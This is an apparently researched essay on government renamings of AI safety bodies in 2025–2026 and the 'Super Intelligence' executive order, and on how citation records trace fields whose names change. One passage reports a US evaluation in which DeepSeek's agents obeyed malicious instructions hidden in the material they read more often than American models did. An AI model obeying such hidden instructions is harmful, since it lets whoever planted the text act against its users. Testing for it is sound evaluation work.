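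Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported on 29 May 2025 that officials planned to announce the new name within days. According to a source who had seen an early draft of the press release, the body would keep largely the same duties, including work with other countries. On 3 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. Officials had apparently been prepared to keep the word "safety" only days earlier, and it is not public who removed it or why.

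Lutnick's announcement kept the testing programme. The center would make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluate models for risks to national security, especially from cyber-attacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign models and defend American companies against foreign regulation he considered unnecessary. Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" as the more respectable word. Lutnick also dropped "safety", but he complained that earlier officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

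The center's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, shows how old methods can serve a new purpose. One part tested whether AI agents would obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading. American frontier models obeyed them far less often than DeepSeek's did. The center had worked on this kind of test, called agent hijacking, in January 2025, under its old name. Another part checked how often models repeated the Chinese government's narratives, a subject the old institute had not taken up. Repeating them is a kind of bias, but not the kind that AI ethics researchers had been asking NIST to measure.

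In May 2026 NIST also removed "Safety" from the consortium's name, making it the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said the change was "to reflect the group's newly expanded goals", according to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. Those goals included promoting innovation and the adoption of AI. NIST said that reorienting the consortium would help it carry out Trump's AI action plan. It set up six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI, invited new members, and said the consortium would "continue some of its previous work".

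"Some" is more candid than Kyle's "won't change". The task groups still deal with measurement, which NIST has worked on since 1901 and which doesn't depend much on anyone's view of AI risk. But NIST founded the consortium to support "safe and trustworthy AI", and an organisation that exists to increase a technology's use has a different reason for measuring it. Its members may find fewer faults, or find the same faults and present them as obstacles to adoption. The published goals don't show which will happen.

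### The network and the summits

AI safety institutes in different countries formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. Within a year, two of the best-known members had dropped "safety" from their names. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

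That title describes what the members do together, which is mostly to compare methods of testing. It leaves out what they are testing for, which was convenient because the members now disagreed about it. Canada still had an AI Safety Institute, which had used the abbreviation CAISI since 2024. After June 2025 the American center used the same abbreviation.

| Body | Name in 2024 | Later name | Changed |
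|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | February 2025 |
| US institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 |
| US consortium | AI Safety Institute Consortium | Artificial Intelligence Consortium | May 2026 |
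| Pentagon AI office | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | Super Intelligence Office | November 2026 |

Governments also retitled their series of AI summits each time a new host took over:

- AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023
- AI Seoul Summit, May 2024
- AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025
- AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026

After Bletchley, the summits dropped "safety" from their titles but did not immediately drop the subject. In Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish plans for handling severe risks. The bigger break came in Paris, where the French hosts concentrated on investment and on AI in the public interest. Each host also had its own reasons for choosing a title. India wanted to talk about development, and might have wanted to whatever the Americans thought of the word "safety". The *International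 AI Safety Report* kept its name throughout, and its second edition came out shortly before the New Delhi summit.

### Did renaming save the institutes or narrow them?

Supporters of the institutes can argue that changing their names was a small concession to keep them open. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, which it called dangerous and full of "radical left-wing ideas". An agency called the AI Safety Institute was an obvious target for a government with those views. According to Axios, the institute had narrowly avoided large cuts by DOGE, the cost-cutting team. In 2026 its successor was still testing models.

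The dates weaken this argument. The institute escaped the DOGE cuts in early 2025, months before it changed its name. Axios also reports that both Republicans and Democrats thought the institute was important, which gives another reason for its survival. The consortium, at the same agency, survived the cuts with "Safety" still in its title. It is the closest thing to a comparison group, but a poor one, because its members do much of the work and it costs little to keep. The new name may have protected the center from later attacks, or helped officials who liked its work defend it inside the administration, but there is little evidence of either.

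The British institute did not need a new name to survive, since it was growing and had the government's support. At most, the word "security" protected its standing with the American administration. That standing matters because American companies supply most of the models the institute tests, and they give it access voluntarily.

There is better evidence that the institutes became narrower. Both governments openly dropped work on bias against particular groups of people. This matters because the institutes could examine some models before release, while academics who study discrimination usually have to wait until the public has them. If the institutes don't look for that kind of harm before release, it is unclear who else outside the companies can.

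The American consortium's goals grew, so "narrowed" isn't quite the right word for them, though the added goals, innovation and adoption, can conflict with the old ones. The British institute narrowed its remit in one area and deepened it in others. Researchers who worry mainly about biological weapons or machines escaping human control would have lost very little in either country, and in Britain they gained a good deal of money, while those who worry about who is refused a loan lost the support of both institutes. How people judge the renamings probably depends a good deal on which of these concerns they shared, as in the older quarrel between safety and ethics.

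For the American center, funding is a better indicator than the name. Axios suggested watching how much money the administration gave NIST, whose budget it had proposed to cut.

### "Super Intelligence"

Trump's next renaming concerned AI itself, not safety. In September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then polled his followers on Truth Social, where "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting, instead describes a poll on X whose options included "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence", so there may have been more than one poll.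 The idea became policy within about a week.

On 29 September he signed an executive order that would "replace the term" artificial intelligence, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The White House objected that the old name suggests tools that merely copy human thinking. That is a fair reading of McCarthy's 1955 proposal, though McCarthy also wanted an ambitious name.

The renaming changed very little legally. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

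The White House defined "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* gives that definition as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. For example, the operators of an email filter want to keep junk out of an inbox, so the filter predicts which messages are junk and moves them to another folder. A filter that learned to do this from examples would satisfy the definition, so a federal office should now describe its filter as Super Intelligence.

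The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition and any changes to the existing one. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), a Newsweek article of 6 December, still relies on the borrowed definition and mentions no proposal. Kratsios may have delivered one privately, since it was to go to the president first. Only Congress can put a new definition into law.

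The proposal could matter more than the order. According to the Wiley alert, it could lead to changes in the laws behind NIST's work on AI standards and behind AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. Congress would be changing only the wording if Kratsios keeps the present scope. But if he reserves "Super Intelligence" for the most advanced systems and rewrites the research laws to match, he could shift money away from researchers who work on more ordinary systems.

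### How agencies have used the new term

Some federal agencies adopted the new term quickly, while others hardly used it. According to Newsroom America, Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention centres. The NIH put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms. The Pentagon announced a project using the old term the day after the order, and the Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word, without the capitals Trump wanted. Recent press releases from the Department of Health and Human Services did not use the new term.

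Giella found the same mixture in December. A State Department web page introduced Pax Silica, the department's programme for AI supply chains, as an effort on "Super Intelligence", but used "AI" four times further down. When the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", six of the twelve projects listed from its Office of Science still had "AI" in their names. One of them, AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS), would lose its acronym if it were renamed in the spirit of the order.

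Senior officials pushed harder in some agencies. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, describe an internal cable that extended the change to emails, speeches and official titles but exempted legal language and historical records. At NASA, Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, used internal documents and meeting recordings to show that staff were changing digital systems as well as public communications, and that top officials tried to speed up the work despite employees' concerns. The administrator in the title is Jared Isaacman, the agency's head. Elsewhere, employees wrote guides to the new vocabulary.

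The Pentagon made the largest institutional change on 13 November, when it renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. It had created the office in 2022 by merging several others, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so this was the third name for its main AI organisation in less than a decade. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), a summary of the official announcement, reports that the office got a new logo and web address and that its programmes and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted".

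Eleven days later, the office's redesigned website named only its chief, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, although earlier versions had listed other officials (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for intelligence and command. An anonymous source told Vincent that the previous director had left and that several other senior jobs were vacant.

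The new name didn't cause the vacancies, and the Pentagon could have taken names off its old website just as easily. But staff were already rebuilding the site because of the order, and missing pages are harder to notice on a rebuilt site. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, accepted that new teams reorganise things, but said that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". Companies, Congress and soldiers who use the software need to know who is responsible for it.

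The order has no force outside the federal government, where people have mostly used whichever term they prefer. The next day, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order telling state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" regardless of federal usage. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed that Congress would not use "SI" for ordinary AI. According to a CNBC analysis of companies' third-quarter earnings calls, only Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk used the new term consistently. Executives at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet kept saying "AI".

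Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", and he criticised the Wall Street Journal for not using his term. MIT Technology Review raised the concern that using the term could become a test of loyalty, because the White House had shut Associated Press reporters out of some events after the agency declined to write "Gulf of America". The order poses an unusual risk for researchers, because the administration likes their subject and has stopped liking only its name. Scientists who wrote "climate change" in grant proposals could get into trouble for the subject itself. There is no sign yet that reviewers have marked anyone down for writing "artificial intelligence". But agencies will write their new calls for proposals in the new vocabulary, and applicants tend to copy the language of the call.

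Companies also have to deal with both vocabularies. *AI By Any Other Name* (2026; not the Dr. Dobb's article with the same title), written by the lawyer Jennifer Dickey for the privacy association IAPP, points out that "SI" will appear in federal documents while state laws, contracts and company policies keep using "AI". The terms will often refer to the same systems, but a compliance officer can't assume that they always do.

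### A word that already had a meaning

The main problem, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* before Trump signed the order, was that Trump was rebranding AI with "an existing term of art". Researchers and companies have long used "superintelligence" for an intellect far beyond human ability in almost every field. Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is about whether people could control such a machine.

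The White House has argued that the name "artificial intelligence" no longer fits the strongest systems, and Trump calls the new name "much more accurate". That argument is reasonable for the best models of 2026 but weaker for email filters, which the same definition covers. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. Vincent adds that the change of terminology did not mark any new technological milestone. Lieu would reserve "SI" for models that meet a high standard or come close to it, which would at least let the term distinguish them from other systems.

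The change causes practical trouble because people had begun to make policy with the older meaning. On 23 September 2026, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to prohibit superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Six days later the executive branch adopted nearly the same word for every AI system it owns. Sanders was still calling for the ban in December. A court would use the definition in the bill, so the legal risk is small, but a voter who has learned the word from federal websites could easily think Sanders wants to ban chatbots and spam filters.

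The confusion can also run the other way. On the same day as the Casar and Sanders proposal, Kratsios addressed the UN Security Council on AI and international security. According to Wiley, he described advances in SI as an opportunity for growth and science, and argued against new international bodies that might hold back innovation. By SI he meant AI in general. A delegate who knew only Bostrom's sense of the term might have thought an American official was welcoming machines smarter than any human and opposing international control of them.

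In writing, only a space and two capital letters now distinguish "Super Intelligence," the official term, from "superintelligence," meaning an intellect beyond human ability. The Federal Trade Commission has already confused the two, and they sound the same in speech. Federal officials who need to discuss such an intellect, as those planning for one surely do, will have to use another phrase.

The renaming has also changed older records. The State Department told its staff to leave historical documents as they were, but NIST has retitled its topic page on AI, which it created in June 2017. NIST was editing the page on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. The page is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), and its address has changed to match. Its metadata, which reference software reads, pairs the new title with the old date, so anyone who imports it into a bibliography will get a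 government page on super intelligence dated nine years before Trump's order. Just below the title, the page still links to the AI Risk Management Framework.

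## What citation records show after a change of name

NIST could retitle its web page on AI in a day, but a published paper keeps its title, authors and reference list even if its field later changes its name. Analysts can therefore use databases of papers to check whether the field continued after the change.

Keyword counts are the easiest method, and they work well while researchers keep using the word. When a field drops the word, the count falls whether researchers have given up the work or only renamed it, which is why the cleaned-up NIH grant titles were so hard to interpret. An analyst can add the new word to the search, but only after finding out what it is and whether it means the same thing.

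Direct references don't depend on vocabulary. If a 1988 paper on a "knowledge-based system" cites a 1979 paper on an "expert system", the citation links them despite the different terms. But people also cite papers to criticise them, or because others do.

Two papers are co-cited when a later paper cites both. If many later papers cite the same pair, they are probably on related subjects, even if they share no keywords and neither cites the other. The method depends on later authors knowing both papers. If people working under the new name never read the old literature, nobody cites old and new papers together. The map of AI's two traditions described earlier also relies on co-citation, so it has the same limitation.

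Analysts can also follow authors from a field's old name to its new one. This works best in the first years after the change, because students who enter the field later have published nothing under the old name. Some authors will have changed subject as well as vocabulary. If analysts first sort the authors by keyword, as in the study of safety and ethics co-authorship, this method has the same faults as a keyword search.

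### An invented field

Suppose a field published 1,000 papers under its old name and has published 300 under its new one. Someone who searches for the new name finds 300 of the 1,300 papers, or 23%. If the new papers together cite 600 of the old ones, someone who also follows their references finds 900, or 69%.

Following the reference lists of the 600 old papers might turn up another 250 old papers, which would bring the total to 1,150, or 88%. A patient reader could reach these extra papers, but the first 600 are the ones that people working under the new name have cited.

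The other 400 may have gone uncited for reasons unrelated to renaming, since researchers eventually stop citing most old papers and some papers never attract much notice. The analyst needs to compare the renamed field with a similar one that kept its name and has about 1,000 older papers from the same years and 300 recent ones. If the recent papers there cite 580 of the older ones, 420 go uncited, and there is no sign that renaming did any harm. If they cite 800, only 200 go uncited, and renaming may explain the additional 200 uncited papers in the renamed field.

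Comparing a renamed field with one that kept its name may not show whether the new name reduced citations to older papers, because the two fields probably differ in other ways. Many fields change their names after their reputation collapses, and people also stop citing work they no longer believe in. A better comparison would be a field that suffered the same collapse and kept its name, but there are probably few of these. The dates help a little, because if citations to the old papers were already falling steeply five years before anyone used the new name, the name did not start the fall.

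Very few studies directly test what happens to a field's citations after it changes its name, and none of those described here compares a renamed field with a similar one that kept its name. The closest evidence comes from studies of gradual vocabulary change and of journals that changed their titles.

### Fields whose vocabulary changes

Chavalarias and Cointet (2013), in *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution*, traced the descent of scientific fields in about 200,000 papers on embryology from 1990 to 2010. For each year, they grouped terms that often appeared together in papers and treated each group as a field. They matched each field to the earlier field, or combination of fields, that required the fewest terms to be added or removed. In their illustration, a new group shares three of six terms with one earlier group, two of eight with another, and five of seven with the two combined,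 so they conclude it came from a merger.

The method depends on fields changing little from one year to the next. A field that replaced a tenth of its words every year would be easy to follow, even though only about half of its original vocabulary would remain after six years. If a field replaced most of its words at once, the method would record the end of one field and the start of another.

Aria, D'aniello and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Thematic Evolution in Science Mapping*, object to matching groups by the words they share, because a plain count gives an incidental word the same weight as a central one. They build a network of keywords for each period, with stronger links between keywords that often appear in the same papers, and divide it into themes with a clustering program. They then use PageRank, a formula first developed to rank web pages, to score how central each keyword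 is to its theme. A paper can belong partly to several themes.

They then calculate the strength of the link between an old theme and a new one by averaging two numbers, each between 0 and 1. The first is the share of the old theme's total score that belongs to keywords found in both themes. The second is higher when the shared keywords are central to both themes. They calculate it by multiplying each shared keyword's score in the old theme by its score in the new one, adding the results, dividing by the product of the two themes' total scores, and taking the square root.

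Suppose "expert system" scores 0.4 in an old theme, and "inference engine", "rule" and "diagnosis" score 0.2 each. In the new theme, "knowledge-based system" scores 0.4, and "inference engine", "rule" and "scheduling" score 0.2 each. The shared keywords, "inference engine" and "rule", make up 0.4 of the old theme's total score, so the first number is 0.4. The second is the square root of 0.04 + 0.04, or about 0.28. The link's strength is 0.34.

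If the researchers had kept the name "expert system" and changed nothing else, the strength of the link between the two themes would have been 0.64. The name change would have lowered a plain count of shared keywords by less, from three in four to two in four. A field's name is usually one of its most central keywords, so changing it has a larger effect on a method that gives central keywords more weight. If the two themes shared no keywords, the strength would be zero.

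The method doesn't use references. Papers can belong partly to a theme, which affects how large the theme appears, but the links between periods depend only on keywords. Aria and colleagues suggest adding citations and authorship in future, which would probably help more with renamed fields than refining the keyword scores.

They tested the method on 1,400 articles that the Journal of Informetrics published between 2007 and 2025. In the last of three periods, it found a theme called "science of science", which combined earlier research on collaboration, citation networks and the h-index, a measure of a researcher's citation record. An older program, SciMAT, did not find this theme and showed most of the journal's themes flowing into "bibliometrics". The newer account is more detailed, but there was no independent history of the journal to show which program was right. The journal was also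 not a hard test of tracking a change of name, because 98 of the last period's 149 keywords in SciMAT's analysis had already appeared in the period before.

Before their analysis, Aria and colleagues merged 280 pairs of equivalent keywords, such as "citation" and "citations". An analyst studying expert systems could merge "expert system" with "knowledge-based system" in the same way, and the link in the example would recover its full strength. But the analyst would then be assuming that the two names meant the same thing, which the program was supposed to detect.

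### Journals that change their titles

A journal's change of title is easier to study than a field's change of name, because it has a definite date and the articles often stay much the same. *What's in a name* (Huggett, 2011) examined ten journals that changed their titles in 2000 and found mistaken references to all ten. One article from 1999 was cited 30 times under the correct old title and 5 times under a title that the journal adopted only later. Most of the journals published such mistakes in their own pages around the time of the change.

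Research Trends, which published the study, describes this evidence as anecdotal, and reference lists contain many mistakes anyway. According to *Citation Accuracy in Environmental Science Journals* (2010), 24% of 2,650 citations in five journals contained an error, most often in the authors' names. But renaming did cause these mistakes, because nobody could have put a 1999 article under a title from 2000 if the journal had kept its name. A reader could probably still find the article from its author and year, but an index that matches references by journal title might not, and the article would then lose credit for the citation.

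Indexes can also make a renamed journal look worse than it is. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its articles from the previous two years receive in a given year. Suppose a journal publishes 100 articles a year and changes its title at the start of 2000. In 2001 its 1999 articles receive 250 citations, and its 2000 articles, which fewer people have had time to read and cite, receive 150. An index that treats the two titles as separate journals gives the old one an impact factor of 2.5 and the new one 1.5. Together, the 200 articles have 400 citations, which gives 2.0. In *Re*, a mailing-list message about journal numbering, Morris (2002) quotes instructions for combining a renamed journal's titles in this way.

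The effect seems to last longer than the two years the calculation covers. Tempest's *The effect of journal title changes on impact factors* (2005) found that journals renamed in 1994 and 1995 took longer than predicted to recover. The Scholarly Kitchen's *What's in a Journal Name* (2012), apparently describing the same study, gives an average of three years and adds that authors copy wrong references from one another. In the comments, a librarian recalls that the newsletter *Fluidized Bed Review* changed its title twice in about two years. Each time, the librarian had to tell the subscription agent, who would otherwise have listed the newsletter as unobtainable. The editor later telephoned to thank the library for staying, and could not understand why so many other subscribers had left.

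*What's in a Name*, a study of journal title changes between 1965 and 2020, reports that journals which dropped a country's name or switched to an English title generally became more visible and attracted more international authors and readers. They also published less in their national languages. These journals wanted different authors and readers, so the new title was part of a real change in what they published.

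Renaming a journal probably disrupts citations less than renaming a field can. Someone looking for a journal article already knows it exists and needs only the right reference, but a newcomer to a renamed field may not know there is an older literature to look for.

### The Annals of Eugenics

Work can still be cited after a change of name even as people forget what it was for. The statistician Karl Pearson founded the Annals of Eugenics at University College London in 1925. Eugenics was the attempt to improve human populations by influencing who had children, and the journal's first issue promised "the scientific treatment of racial problems in man" (Obasogie, 2011, *Annals of Human Genetics Does A Little "House Cleaning." Sort Of*). The journal became the Annals of Human Genetics in 1954, a title that described the work it was publishing more accurately, according to the Genetics and Medicine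 Historical Network's *Newsletter No. 15* (2011).

That explanation is believable, because the journal had focused more on genetics and mathematical statistics since Ronald Fisher became editor in 1934. The word "eugenics" was also losing respectability. Lionel Penrose, a geneticist at the same university who opposed eugenics, had the word removed from his department's name, which was, at least for him, a way to reject the old purpose.

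People continued to read the journal's best-known paper. In 1936 Fisher published a method for classifying things by several measurements at once, and illustrated it with the botanist Edgar Anderson's measurements of 150 iris flowers. Statistical software now includes the data, and teachers use them to introduce machine learning. Horst, Hill and Gorman (2022), in *Palmer Archipelago Penguins Data in the palmerpenguins R Package*, write that Fisher's paper is often the first source listed for the data. They wanted a dataset with no connection to eugenics, so they offered teachers measurements of penguins.

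Anyone who looks up the source of the iris data still sees "Annals of Eugenics", because the publisher left the old title on the old articles. But the software lets people use the data "without knowing much about" the flowers, as Horst and colleagues put it, and many students probably never look up the source. People lost sight of the journal's purpose mainly because the data had become separated from the article, and much less because the journal changed its title eighteen years after the paper came out.

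It is also unclear how much geneticists forgot. In 2011 the journal put its volumes from 1925 to 1954 online, with four new articles about their history. Morbid Anatomy's *Annals of Eugenics Journal, 1925-1954, Now Available Online* (2011) quotes the editors' reason as "ongoing use and reference", so researchers were still using the old papers. The journal's editor said that the field's eugenic origins "shouldn't be forgotten". Obasogie replied that the journal's past was hardly a secret, since major university libraries had the printed volumes and people in the area had discussed them for years. Guest's *What Makes a Good Theory, and How Do We Make a Theory Good?* (2024) asks whether the new title helps to hide a history that scientists ought to document and condemn. They may all be right about different people, since a historian of genetics is much more likely to know the old title than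 a student learning to classify flowers.

A reader could follow every reference in the journal and still miss a good deal. Sushma Jansari, who worked on putting the old volumes online, was clearing her office for a move when she found a passport in the bottom drawer of her filing cabinet. It had belonged to Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics". A colleague then showed her a room of papers from Galton's laboratory. One folder held an 1810 contract that leased a two-year-old boy from St Vincent for seven years, for £200, to people who exhibited him because of a rare skin condition. The university sent the most important material to its special collections. The journal's citation record would have been the same if staff had thrown the folder away.

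Users of Fisher's statistics can do without this history more easily than geneticists can. *RA Fisher and the science of hatred* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, argues that his methods "hold up just fine" without his racism. Geneticists make claims about human heredity, which was the subject of eugenics. In 2021, after critics called an article in its journal a defence of Fisher's eugenic work, Britain's Genetics Society asked outside researchers to examine its links with the movement. The resulting history, *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026), describes a 1927 letter in which the Eugenics Society asked the geneticists for support. A month later the Eugenics Society elected four of them as members, including a co-founder of the Genetics Society. Aylward and colleagues learned this from the societies' papers, which a count of journal citations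 would not include.

### Other reasons for missing references

Researchers also lose track of earlier work without a change of name. Margaret Masterman was one of the first people to attempt machine translation, which she based on meaning rather than grammar. Guest quotes the computer scientist Yorick Wilks, who thought she was about twenty years ahead of her time. By his account, her ideas became part of the "common stock" of AI, but the references did not lead back to her because her students wrote some of them up later and other people discovered some independently. Guest blames this partly on the exclusion of women from the field's history.

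The case combines two processes that can look the same in a citation count. Her students' versions became common knowledge, an example of what Merton called obliteration by incorporation. Someone else also rediscovered the idea independently and had to repeat the work.

Timing can help separate these explanations from the effect of a new name. If a field has absorbed an idea, citations to the original paper should fall gradually as the idea spreads through textbooks, including in fields that kept their names. A paper that is rediscovered late gets few citations for many years, and then citations rise suddenly. An article in the same issue of Research Trends as Huggett's calls such papers "sleeping beauties". If a new name caused the loss, citations from people who adopt it should drop soon afterwards, while people who keep the old name should continue to cite the paper.

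Analysts would also have to read some of the papers. In the invented field, they might read a random 50 of the 400 old papers that nobody using the new name cites. Perhaps 30 contain results that no longer interest anyone, 15 contain ideas now standard in textbooks, and 5 contain findings that someone has since published as new. Only those 5 are good candidates for lost knowledge. If the sample is typical, about 40 of the 400 are good candidates, and some of the later researchers would have missed the earlier work even without the name change.

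### What would help

The most reliable remedy for a single paper is an identifier that stays the same whatever happens to the journal. The digital object identifier of Fisher's 1936 paper contains the serial number of the Annals of Human Genetics, so a reader who has only the identifier will still reach the right article.

Serial numbers are less stable. According to the rule that Morris quotes, a journal gets a new one when its title changes but keeps its number when it changes publisher. The old number can still help identify a journal. Scientific American's *When journal articles are hard to find* describes a librarian's search for an article in "Endocrine Journal", a title used by a Japanese journal and also, for less than two years, by the journal now called *Endocrine*. The librarian used the serial number to work out which one had published the article.

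*Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals* (2025) reports that, probably because of a software error, many references to articles in these journals wrongly point to article number 1 of the same volume. Five of the ten most cited articles in *Nature Communications* are number 1 in their volumes. These journals had not changed their names, so an analyst who found a similar pattern in a renamed journal would have to rule out a database error before attributing it to the new name.

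Listing former names takes little effort. Texas A&M University Libraries' catalogue entry for *Annals of human genetics* gives "Annals of eugenics" as the previous title. Springer Nature's *Journal titles with name changes* lists old and new titles with dates. For example, *Experientia* became *Cellular and Molecular Life Sciences* in 1996. The publisher warns that the list is incomplete. Researchers could do the same for fields by putting the old name among a paper's keywords, but someone hiding from a hostile official can't do that, and someone escaping a bad reputation may not want to.

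Subject indexes can link the names for everyone else. If an index treats the invented field's two names as equivalent, a search for the new name should find all 1,300 papers instead of 300, as long as indexers have labelled them properly. That is a better result than following references gives, and it doesn't depend on what the new papers cite. But indexers can choose terms that are too general or emphasise the wrong ones, as Chavalarias and Cointet point out. They could also link names that aren't equivalent. For example, "knowledge-based system" covers more than "expert system", and many people who worked on machine learning never thought of it as AI.

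Each link should therefore include dates and who used the name. An entry for "Super Intelligence" would need a note that the US government has used the term for all AI since September 2026. Otherwise, someone looking for Bostrom's book could get thousands of federal documents about ordinary software.
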